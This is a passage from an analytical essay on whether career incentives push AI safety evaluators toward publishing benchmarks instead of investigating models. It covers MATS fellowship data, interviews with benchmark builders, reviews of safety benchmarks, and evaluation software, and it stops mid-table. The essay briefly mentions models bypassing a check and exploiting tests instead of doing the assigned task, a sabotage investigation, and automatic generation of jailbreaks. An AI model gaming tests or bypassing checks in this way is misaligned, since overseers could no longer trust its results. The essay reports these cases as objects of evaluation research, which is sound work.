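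Fellows may also be under less pressure to produce something quickly than it seems. They can apply for another six to twelve months of funding. This resembles the lemonade-stand game with an early cut-off, but about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got the extension. Some fellows presumably don't apply because they expect a refusal, so extensions are somewhat harder to get than that figure suggests.

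### What fellows gain, and what applicants now practise

Many alumni see the fellowship partly as a credential. When MATS surveyed them in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said it had helped by increasing their research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. The survey's written summary ranks connections and résumés ahead of skills, but the table has skills first.

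The survey's 123 respondents chose to take part, and successful alumni are probably more likely to reply. That should inflate reports of how much the programme helped, but it is less clear whether it would skew answers towards résumé benefits over skills.

An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, received replies from 72 alumni, 46% of those it covered. When asked about hiring rounds they had been through, 49% said that MATS had improved their skills and 38% said that it had given them legible career capital. Two thirds had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers where posts don't need a headline score.

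MATS has since changed its tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant who joined an OpenAI stream in autumn 2026, describes a coding assessment about writing good evaluations of language models' outputs. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, but was still admitted. The applicant thinks an essay proposing a research project was the main reason for the interview. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS lists a 20-minute reasoning test for all applicants. It also lists assessments of research taste and technical implementation for those doing experimental research, with three to five hours for the coding part.

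A test of writing evaluations is closer to the job than a general programming puzzle, and may predict performance better. It also gives newcomers a reason to practise turning a model's behaviour into a score before they have a mentor. The research-taste test instead rewards thinking of explanations and ways to check them. The weight MATS gives each test could therefore influence which kind of evaluation its fellows are best prepared to build.

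## Accounts from builders, mentors and trainees

MATS's admissions data show who gets in, but not why a trainee builds a benchmark instead of investigating a model. Most of the available evidence on that comes from people describing their own choices or those of people they train.

### Benchmarks that nobody updates

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

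The builders hoped that their benchmarks would help people compare models and hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used them. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference. He had meant to keep improving it, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone had adopted it. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

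The fifth did update his datasets regularly. He expected AI companies to train on any prompt he published, after which models would no longer fail on it, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date.

The others gave reasons other than careers for stopping, including cost and, in one case, the difficulty of getting fresh data. The builder who lost his incentive wanted users, and might have kept going if he had found some. Careers could still be part of the explanation, because a new benchmark can become a paper, while an update adds little to a CV. Changing a benchmark also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, which spoils it as a contest. Orr and Kang's *AI as a sport* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite, is about this competitive side of benchmarking.

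The builders in industry used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks for their own companies' safety evaluations, and kept adapting their methods. Li and colleagues connect this to interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who use benchmarks at work or have decided against them. The interviewees generally knew the weaknesses of benchmarks and often thought benchmarks weren't a sufficient basis for decisions. Many built internal tools instead, which they rarely shared.

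Someone who publishes a fixed benchmark may therefore do work closer to investigation in their day job. Holmstrom's model of career concerns allows for such a change once a person has a secure position, but the reason may simply be that companies need to know how their own products behave. This adaptive work stays inside the company, so a builder who wants to move elsewhere can show outsiders the benchmark but probably not the investigation, even if the investigation was more useful.

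A careful benchmark can also take a long time to build. The builder who worked on mental health needed experts to agree on which replies were harmful, but found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to do so. He organised training sessions, long group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another builder didn't want to force agreement, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. She wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views, which would make it harder to sum up a model's safety in one number. An employer who looks only at the final score would miss the work that both approaches require.

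Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited the five mainly through their own contacts and social media. Even if they had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with anything from about 28% to 99% of all builders leaving their benchmarks unchanged. None of the five is described as working on dangerous capabilities or on models that deceive their overseers, where practice may differ. The interviewers asked about validity and updating, not hiring, so the absence of career motives from the findings is little evidence that builders don't have them.

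### Publication pressure in a neighbouring field

Researchers in "AI for social impact" have talked about career pressure much more directly. They build AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies, for groups such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. Like an open-ended investigation, this work can take a long time and may never lead to a paper. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of these researchers, most of them academics, between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*.

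One interviewee said that PhD students who avoid fieldwork can publish about three papers a year, while a student on a social impact project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. Another said that computer science's culture of rewarding people for publishing many papers made it harder to do the deep work they wanted to do.

One interviewee said that early in their career no venue would take papers about fieldwork, so they wrote papers about new methods, "smuggled" the fieldwork in as an application, and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements that weren't very useful. One of the study's four authors also described adding trivial theorems to papers to satisfy traditional reviewers.

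This is the most direct testimony that researchers change their work to suit the people who judge it. But these two researchers kept doing the fieldwork and added something that their judges could easily assess, which took some extra time. An evaluation builder could do the same by attaching a small benchmark to an investigation that didn't need one. If that is the usual response, a count of published benchmarks would exaggerate how much investigation has been lost.

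Majumdar and colleagues recruited researchers who had published in social impact venues, so their sample probably underrepresents people who gave in to publication pressure completely and left for easier topics. On the other hand, the interviewers were trying to find out why projects never reached real users, and interviewees may have overstated publication pressure because it is a comfortable explanation for failure. Interviewees also blamed missing data, lack of money and partner organisations that lost interest.

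Several of the venues used for recruitment are conference tracks or workshops devoted to AI for social impact, which the interviewee who smuggled in fieldwork had lacked. This is encouraging because it suggests that a field can make neglected work publishable, although the complaints about counting papers continued after it did.

### The argument over what MATS rewards

The best-known exchange about career pressure within AI safety took place in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). In the essay, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organisations. Kidd said the essay contained a lot of hot takes, and declared a conflict of interest as a founder. Commenters went on to discuss whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse.

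Kidd believed the standard had risen with every programme. MATS had admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and fellows' coding scores and mentor ratings had gone up. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the typical fellow had become worse. He wrote that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

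Kidd rejected that figure. In the same discussion, someone who had been a fellow in two cohorts, four rounds apart, said that the criticism was somewhat true but that most fellows were very concerned about the danger. The former fellow guessed that quality had gone down slightly, though the earlier cohort had also contained more very incompetent people.

Habryka also disputed what Kidd's numbers meant. The admission rate would also fall if more people were trying to look good to the selectors, so the fall can't show that the selectors choose well. Mentor ratings might be rising because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted little beyond machine-learning skill. The employers who hire for that skill have the most money and offer some of the most prestigious jobs, and Habryka thought they were pulling the programme towards their own needs.

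Kidd replied that this reading of the ratings was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about how well fellows could carry out research, and less about how much fellows knew about AI safety strategy. Kidd considered this "a feature, not a bug", and said that even mentors whom Habryka rated highly seemed to think people could learn strategy on the job. Kidd also agreed that fellows spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and thought this was good. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows had engaged with them.

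MATS's own analyses weaken one part of Kidd's case, because coding scores in three cohorts didn't predict what mentors thought of the fellows. Kidd's concession about the ratings weakens another part, because if the mentors changed, higher ratings could mean either that fellows improved or that the new mentors wanted something easier to find.

However, Habryka's argument is mainly about which people a programme selects and trains, so it could be right even if no fellow ever chose a project to impress an employer. It also contrasts experimental skill with strategic understanding, which is different from contrasting benchmarks with investigations. The team that investigated why Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check, and found the reason, needed experimental skill, and a well-funded employer might have been glad to hire any of its members.

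A mentor who joined the discussion wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, "the scholars' careers will benefit most from legible ...". Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had seemed rather shallow to the mentor, who had only skimmed them and granted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. For the latest cohort, the mentor had therefore chosen people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything. The mentor did not yet know how this would turn out.

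The mentor is almost certainly Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. The comment's focus on understanding how intelligence works matches Ngo's research, and the freedom it describes matches his MATS page, *Richard Ngo*, where the only condition is that fellows try to understand something interesting clearly. On another MATS page, for more philosophical projects, Ngo says he chooses fellows mainly for clarity of reasoning.

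Ngo wants to free fellows from the pressure to produce and requires no qualifications, but still looks at applicants' past work and is excited about those who have written great blog posts or done creative projects. A blog post can at least show how its author reasons. MATS as a whole seems to expect something similar. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, describes some tangible research output as, for practical purposes, a requirement.

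Not everyone finds a mentor like Ngo. One applicant, who was new to AI and had no doctorate or coding skills, wanted to spend the fellowship thinking, writing and being challenged until they found a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. That could reflect career pressure on the mentors, but a mentor with a good hypothesis also has an obvious reason to want it tested.

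A harsher critic accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment. Kidd answered that the accusation referred to two mentors, and that expert advice and feedback from past fellows had informed the decision. The critic then praised MATS as impressively well run, but maintained that people who join the field tend to move from the hardest problems to easier, less useful ones. This could happen even without career pressure, because easier problems give people the satisfaction of making progress.

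### Trying benchmark work before looking for a job

In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, Declan, a former iOS engineer who was changing careers, describes trying out several kinds of work. The organisation CaML asked Declan to add its benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty to Inspect's public collection of evaluations. Declan finished within three weeks, using the coding agent Claude Code for the first time, and the maintainers accepted the contribution.

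The work appealed to Declan mostly because it was familiar. Writing to a specification, building tools and checking test coverage were closer to Declan's old job than anything else in the career change so far. Declan enjoyed it more than the other trial projects, though perhaps not quite as much as iOS development. The post also mentions being in a much better position to "hit the ground running and get a job".

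Job prospects were part of Declan's decision, but so were skill and enjoyment, which favored the same choice. A software engineer with no interest in what employers thought might also have preferred this work to reading a model's logs for two months. Declan hadn't designed the benchmark and suspected that creating an evaluation was one of the easier tasks in the field. The accepted contribution gives an employer good evidence that Declan can write software to someone else's standard, but weak evidence about whether Declan can decide what is worth measuring.

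Declan was less sure that the work did any good. Some AI safety people had argued that most evaluations help companies make their models more capable by giving them something to improve on. Jay Bailey, who had reviewed the contribution, replied that they had a point. Bailey suggested that anyone publishing an evaluation should ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it. The answer might be no for a test of advanced mathematics, but it might well be yes for a test of moral reasoning.

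*Twitter thread on AI safety evals* gives a similar warning to newcomers. Evals are easier to start than most research, which can hide how hard it is to make a good one. As in other sciences, a few are probably far better than the rest. The thread also argues that demonstrations and real incidents will usually do more than evals to make people act, so builders should have a reason to think their own evals will matter. A beginner could choose evals in good faith because they are easy to start and never notice these problems, especially if the first project impresses an employer.

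### People who were hired without a benchmark

If career pressure were overwhelming, people who chose investigation should have trouble finding work. Nobody seems to have published a first-hand account of turning down a benchmark project for an investigation and getting a job because of it. The closest is Ngo's history, described in the comment under Kidd's essay, which includes a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans that consisted of basically sitting around and thinking about AI safety for three months. The internship produced some blog posts but nothing particularly legible, and the mentor thought it had encouraged deeper thinking later.

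Ngo went on to DeepMind's alignment team and OpenAI's governance team. However, *Richard Ngo*, a career profile on The Org, lists an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presumably the same one, in the summer of 2018 and a start at DeepMind that October. If the profile is right, DeepMind may have decided to hire Ngo before the internship had produced much. The field was also far smaller then, and an employer could more easily learn about a candidate by asking around.

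More recently, some people have found jobs after doing work that wasn't a benchmark. Several former fellows of one MATS stream, which works mainly on training methods and models' inner workings, went on to Anthropic or Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But these examples come from the mentors' recruitment material, and mentors have no reason to list fellows who did equally good work and couldn't find a job. Most of the fellows who were hired had also produced papers or techniques that an outsider could recognise, so their cases show that a benchmark isn't necessary but don't show that someone can get hired without legible results.

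Extra time may make the choice less stark. In *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many fellows reported that they often produced legible work only during the extension after the main programme. They finished the main programme with momentum but far from publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it gave fellows more time to explore independently and work with people in other streams.

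The same months therefore gave fellows both more freedom and more to show employers, which is consistent with the two competing mainly near a deadline. A fellow who doesn't get an extension could leave without a finished result or much experience of exploring.

### How many people give in

These accounts make the second link in the claim about careers plausible. Ngo, a mentor who has watched several cohorts, describes the incentive, and two researchers in a neighbouring field admit they changed their papers because of similar pressure. But people can feel pressure without acting on it, and nobody has measured how many evaluation builders would have done other work if they hadn't needed a job.

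The people most affected by career pressure may be the hardest to hear from. Some who have built benchmarks for years may have come to like them and would honestly report no pressure, while others may have disliked the pressure enough to leave. Those who stay and complain might overestimate its effect, because blaming the job market for a shallow project is more pleasant than admitting that a deeper one was too difficult.

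Ngo deliberately picked people who seemed unlikely to feel the pressure. If the cohort did excellent work, that would show that such people exist and can use the freedom well, but not what the other fellows would do with the same freedom.

MATS already surveys its alumni, and could ask which project they would have chosen if their next job had been guaranteed. The answers would be hypothetical and open to the same self-flattery. They would be more informative if MATS asked fellows on their first day, before they had a disappointing project to justify, and again after they had found a job. Many fellows would probably answer that their mentor chose the project, in which case the mentors' incentives matter more than their own.

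## Reviews of published safety benchmarks

Researchers can count and grade published benchmarks without knowing why people built them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming". They read the papers in batches and coded each benchmark by hand, and a second author checked every entry. They found no new kinds of method after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to be sure.

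The 210 benchmarks are therefore neither a complete count nor a random sample, and Yu and colleagues describe their percentages as indicative trends. They also define safety broadly, including fairness in medicine and leaks of private data as well as the dangerous capabilities that groups like METR test for.

### Fixed tests for familiar risks

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk. They put 170 (81%) in the most familiar category, which uses prompts chosen in advance to test for a documented problem. Another 33 looked for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by automatically generating new jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). Five dealt with problems that machine learning researchers knew well but safety testers had mostly ignored, and two found behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

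This is weaker evidence that the field neglects exploration than it looks, because 89% of the benchmarks used fixed data, and a fixed set of questions mostly reveals what its author thought to ask about. Fixed data also goes out of date, and builders who never learn whether anyone uses their benchmark have little reason to update it.

For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of cases a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About two thirds tested a single exchange with the model, although people often reveal what they want over a longer conversation.

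Yu and colleagues show that a model can have similar refusal rates for two kinds of harmful request but answer far more of one kind in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 81% of one benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of its requests for violent or extremist content. In a large collection of real chatbot queries, sexual content appeared in 5.9% and violent or extremist content in only 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the proportion of requests that the model didn't refuse gives about 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, a tenfold difference. (The paper's main table mixes up the two categories, but its appendix has them right.) The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's, and it doesn't account for severity, though one answer that helps an extremist could matter more than many obscene stories.

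Benchmark builders can fix some of these faults. Yu and colleagues built their own benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. It includes long conversations and weights failures by how common and how serious each problem is. However, a language model marks the replies, and it agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of the 30 replies that both marked.

### Missing error bars and contested definitions

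Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks came with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but that this was typically a disclaimer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test to language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed the rest to 445. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of them. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), which on a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing about three quarters of the time. The percentages are therefore rough, but disagreement between reviewers could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority.

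The omission matters for tests of ordinary size. Suppose two models refuse 90% and 93% of 300 harmful requests. If the models were equally safe, and chance affected each one's replies separately, a gap at least this big would appear about one time in five. A reader who sees only the two scores would probably conclude that the second model was safer.

Benchmark builders may leave out error bars because reviewers and employers don't ask for them, which would fit the claim that career incentives shape evaluations. Habit could also explain the omission. Saving time can't be the reason, since adding an error bar takes minutes.

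The same review found that 78% of papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Of all the papers, 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only about 8% of the 445 papers were about alignment, so the review mostly describes language-model research in general and is useful as a comparison. Four fifths of the benchmarks relied at least partly on checking for an exact answer, which suggests that safety researchers, like the rest of machine learning, prefer tests that are easy to score. Hiring in AI safety can't be the main reason for such a widespread preference, although the wider field also rewards people for publishing quickly.

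*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The team, at the European Commission's research centre, started from well-known critiques and followed the citations to find others. The critics describe poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, developers who game the results, and misaligned incentives. A review of critiques can show which faults people have noticed, but not how common those faults are.

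Eriksson and colleagues also cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues, in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people had begun using language models. That was enough reason for researchers to build safety tests, regardless of any career benefit.

### The capability-correlation test

When a company trains a larger model, the model's scores on safety benchmarks may rise along with its other scores. The company could then advertise ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and gives a three-step test for whether a benchmark allows it.

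The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination captured 71% of the variation, so they used each model's score on it as a measure of general capability. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on a safety benchmark.

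With no ties, the rank correlation for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five imaginary models, with rank 1 the lowest:

| Model | Capability | Safety benchmark A | Safety benchmark B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For benchmark A, the squared differences add up to 4, which gives a correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For benchmark B they add up to 26, which gives 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer could expect to do better on A just by making its model more capable, but not on B.

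TruthfulQA behaves like benchmark A. It has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception. Its correlation with general capability was 0.81, about the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. The capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low, so TruthfulQA clearly fails to meet that cutoff. It also correlated at 0.83 with the computing power used to train a model.

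HarmBench is more like benchmark B when testers use jailbreaks that people have written and shared. It covers 410 harmful behaviours, and Ren and colleagues scored each model by the share of attacks it resisted. The correlation between this score and capability was −0.31, so the benchmark passes. With only 26 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.1, so more capable models may have been slightly easier to jailbreak, or there may have been no relationship.

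Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A builder's choice of formula can determine how close that tie is. When they measured whether models know how confident to be, one common formula, which mixes accuracy into its result, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another correlated at only 0.20.

Passing the test doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. One that assigned scores by coin toss would usually pass. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets a fuller standard, in which tests of the same thing should also agree with each other. If two honesty benchmarks are unrelated to capability and to each other, they can't both be measuring honesty well.

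A benchmark that fails this test can still be useful. More capable models may be better at avoiding misconceptions, although Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that won't improve by themselves. We would expect scores on dangerous-capability evaluations to be closely linked to general capability. Scores on a benchmark of knowledge useful for biological weapons had a correlation of −0.88 with capability, which was negative because Ren and colleagues counted more dangerous knowledge as less safe. A bigger model tends to score worse on this benchmark, so a developer can't present scaling as safety progress, and the benchmark doesn't fail the test.

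Ren and colleagues also found that a builder's warnings may not protect a benchmark from misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ includes a set of questions on which results correlate with capability at 0.77. The BBQ paper makes clear that these questions are meant only for comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported results on them as a measure of safety.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations can change. Ren et al. suspected that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from general capability but had since become tests of it, so they recommended checking the correlations regularly. Eriksson et al. and Yu et al. both cite Ren et al.'s findings as a reason to doubt safety benchmarks.

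Employers can ask applicants for the result of this test. A reader cannot see this flaw in a benchmark paper with scores for three models, but an applicant who ran the benchmark on 25 models could report the correlation in one line.

### How benchmarks got their own track at NeurIPS

Before 2021, benchmark builders, like investigators, had trouble publishing because their work often didn't look like a normal machine learning paper, which usually presents a new algorithm. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's three main conferences, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track to give them a venue. The track publishes in the conference's proceedings, so a benchmark paper can earn its author a NeurIPS publication. In 2025, NeurIPS gave one of its four best-paper awards to a paper from the track.

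The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). It accepted 25.3% of the 2024 submissions, or about 460 papers, while the main programme accepted 25.8%. The chairs don't give counts for the track's first two years or an acceptance figure for 2025, and the track's 2026 numbers don't seem to be public yet.

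Submissions to the NeurIPS benchmark track rose by 84% between 2023 and 2024, while registrations for the whole conference rose by 21%. The following year, benchmark submissions rose by 10% and registrations by 34%. Submissions to the main track grew by 38% that year, from 15,671 (Paper Copilot's count) to 21,575 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). The benchmark track received about 12 submissions for every 100 to the main track in 2024, and about nine in 2025.

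The NeurIPS main track has kept growing. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers, about 50% more than in 2025, so the benchmark track would have needed to grow by half to keep pace. The 2025 figures show no sign of a rush to build benchmarks for career reasons, but the benchmark track covers all of machine learning, and safety benchmarks could have multiplied within it.

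The chairs also report that reviewers gave the track's papers higher and more tightly bunched scores than main-track papers received. They think this is partly because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than an algorithm, and partly because people disagree about which datasets matter. Two papers with the same average score could differ greatly in merit, so the chairs asked senior reviewers to rank papers and to justify keeping any with low scores. In a NeurIPS survey of 155 of the track's reviewers, 11% said they had judged submissions without looking at the data. If expert reviewers have trouble telling a good benchmark from an adequate one, a recruiter with an hour to spare will probably do worse, which would make a benchmark paper a poor signal in Spence's sense.

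In 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets. It now defines evaluation to include audits, red-teaming and qualitative study designs, and welcomes negative results. A submission doesn't need a new model or a better score than earlier work. According to the call for papers, accepted work will appear in the proceedings alongside main-track papers, so researchers who do these kinds of studies can now aim for the same credential as those who build benchmarks.

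This change could help show how much the old rules mattered. In 2025, 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. If that share falls sharply under the new rules, some researchers were probably already doing other kinds of evaluation, or wanted to, but had nowhere good to publish it. If it hardly changes, the track's name and scope weren't holding researchers back. Reviewers may also take a few years to get used to judging such work, so one year's results won't be conclusive.

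### Evaluations that nobody counts

Readers can infer little about the balance of the field from a count of published benchmarks unless they also know how much other work evaluators do. Suppose evaluators finish 100 benchmarks and 100 investigations in a year, and 80 of the benchmarks and ten of the investigations become conference papers. Benchmarks would then make up 89% of the published work but only half of the projects. Changes in publication rates can also create an apparent trend. A new conference track could double the number of benchmarks that get published, from 40 to 80, without anyone building an extra one.

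The reviews' selection criteria favored benchmarks. Yu and colleagues and Bean and colleagues both required the word "benchmark", and Bean and colleagues kept only papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Both reviews would have found almost nothing but benchmarks even in a field where most people did investigations. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately excluded qualitative methods. These choices were sensible for studying the quality of benchmarks, but they make the reviews unsuitable for measuring how common benchmarks are.

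A wider search can still miss investigations if it concentrates on academic papers. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety, whether or not they were about benchmarks. That number excludes company reports, model cards and system cards, which are documents describing a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. They tracked 24 such items separately and used 11 of them as background. They also discuss a METR report that describes models exploiting their tests instead of doing the assigned task, which is the kind of thing an investigator might find.

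Ulurmak and Kurban had a good reason for the separation, since a company's description of its own safety work is not independent evidence. But the separation excludes places where investigations often appear. For example, OpenAI published its goblin investigation itself, and UK AISI did the same with its sabotage investigation. Some investigations, such as *Model Incrimination*, appear in the conference literature, but a search for the word "benchmark" could easily miss them.

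Private work includes both the red-teaming that Li and colleagues' interviewees described and automated tests like Anthropic's, so counting it could raise or lower the share of evaluations that are benchmarks. It would probably lower the share, because scored tests are easier to publish, but nobody knows by how much.

A better count could start from the major models released in one year. Researchers could list the safety claims in each model's system card and in outside reports, and record whether each claim rests on a fixed test or on an investigation. This would cover evaluations that influenced a release, even if no one wrote a paper about them. It would still miss work that companies keep private. To capture that, evaluation teams would have to log each project when they start it, including the ones they later abandon, and share the totals.

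### Why the reviews can't identify a cause

Even a complete count of benchmarks wouldn't show what role careers played in which ones got built. Yu et al. and Bean et al. recorded what each benchmark measures and how its builders score it, but not whether the builders were looking for a job, who paid them, or what they would have worked on otherwise.

Several other causes would produce the same literature, including benchmark saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, and in 43% of those less than two years old. When benchmarks stop working this quickly, researchers need a steady supply of new ones, and would publish many benchmark papers even if employers ignored them.

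The reviewers offer their own explanations. Eriksson and colleagues emphasise commercial competition and a research culture that values getting the top score. Yu and colleagues see safety benchmarks as an extension of computer science's long-standing habit of comparing systems on standard tests, and warn that "legible metrics satisfy multiple stakeholders" while missing what matters to the people affected. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies want good publicity and that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The suggestion about grants is closest to the claim about careers, but it concerns how researchers label their work more than what they choose to build. None of the reviews tests these explanations against each other.

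Adding the builders' career stage to the table of 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues compiled could help test whether people build hasty benchmarks to get hired. If they do, students and fellows should produce more of them than permanent staff do. However, permanent staff may also have more money, better access to models, and colleagues who catch mistakes, so a difference in quality wouldn't prove much. The table also excludes the work of people who chose to investigate a model instead of building a benchmark.

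## How evaluation software and its contributors developed

People in this field publish code as well as papers, and many contribute to shared evaluation software. When a project's maintainers accept, or "merge", a contribution, the public record shows who wrote it. Much of this software provides evaluation frameworks, which give people a standard way to write, run and score evaluations. Frameworks made scored tests easier to build, which could have shifted the field towards benchmarks even without any interest from employers.

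### From EleutherAI's harness to METR's task format

EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community, has developed the LM Evaluation Harness since about 2021. The harness runs many published benchmarks on any language model with the same code. Shared code matters because a model's score can depend on how the questions are formatted. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 56.7% on a set of school science questions in one common format and 81.3% on the same questions in another. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did better in the first format, with 38.0% against 26.6%. If a company compares its model's score with a rival's published score without knowing which format the rival used, the difference may therefore reflect the formats more than the models.

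Small choices in the code also affect scores. Averaging results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by subject instead of by question changes the score by several percentage points. With the harness, one person can work out such details and everyone else can reuse the code.

The harness works best on questions whose answers a computer can check. A model can word a correct answer in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the language models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Multiple-choice questions avoid it, so the preference for easily scored tests has a technical cause separate from career incentives.

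Thirty people signed the harness paper. It marks three as lead authors and four as second authors, and lists the other 23 alphabetically.

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that Google researchers organised and published in 2022, offered credit to many more people by making contributors co-authors if their tasks were accepted. The paper has more than 440 authors from 132 institutions. In the simplest format, a contributor supplied a file of questions with target answers and chose a metric, so a small scored test could earn someone co-authorship of a widely read paper. But an employer learns very little from a name in a list of 440 without looking up the task.

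HELM, also from 2022, had about 50 authors, mostly at Stanford. They chose the tests themselves and ran 30 models under the same conditions, measuring bias, toxicity and several other properties as well as accuracy. Readers could compare models more easily because they no longer had to piece together scores that each developer had produced in its own way.

OpenAI published OpenAI Evals in March 2023, on the day it announced GPT-4. It offered earlier access to the model to developers whose evaluations it merged, while others had to join a waiting list. For a time, the project refused evaluations with custom code, so contributors had to fit their ideas into its existing templates. A developer might have wanted GPT-4 for a product and had no interest in a safety job, so even a large number of contributions would be poor evidence about career incentives.

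In early 2024, METR published its task format for tests in which an agent works on a computer for a long time. Task writers supplied the instructions, the code to set up the machine and, where possible, a scoring function. Otherwise, a person could mark the result. METR paid some outsiders for tasks. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes used METR's tasks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

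### What Inspect standardises

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. Its creator, J.J. Allaire, had already founded the software company RStudio and presumably didn't need another line on CV. UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, builds up an evaluation from a few parts. One example tests whether a model gives good advice on computer security:

1. The dataset pairs each question with a reference answer. One question asks how to store passwords securely, and the reference answer recommends strong hashing with salt.
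2. The solver gets an answer from the model. Here it tells the model to reply briefly as a security expert and then sends the question. In other evaluations the solver is an agent that uses tools over many turns.
3. The scorer compares the model's answer with the reference. Exact text matching would reject good answers in different words, so this example has a language model do the grading.
4. Inspect saves a log, which researchers can open in a viewer to read individual replies and their scores.

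The example takes fewer than 30 lines of code, and one command runs it on models from more than 20 providers. The model being tested grades its own answers unless the builder chooses another grader.

Most of what researchers did in the study of Kimi K2 Thinking would fit the same structure:

| Part | Security benchmark | Study of Kimi |
| --- | --- | --- |
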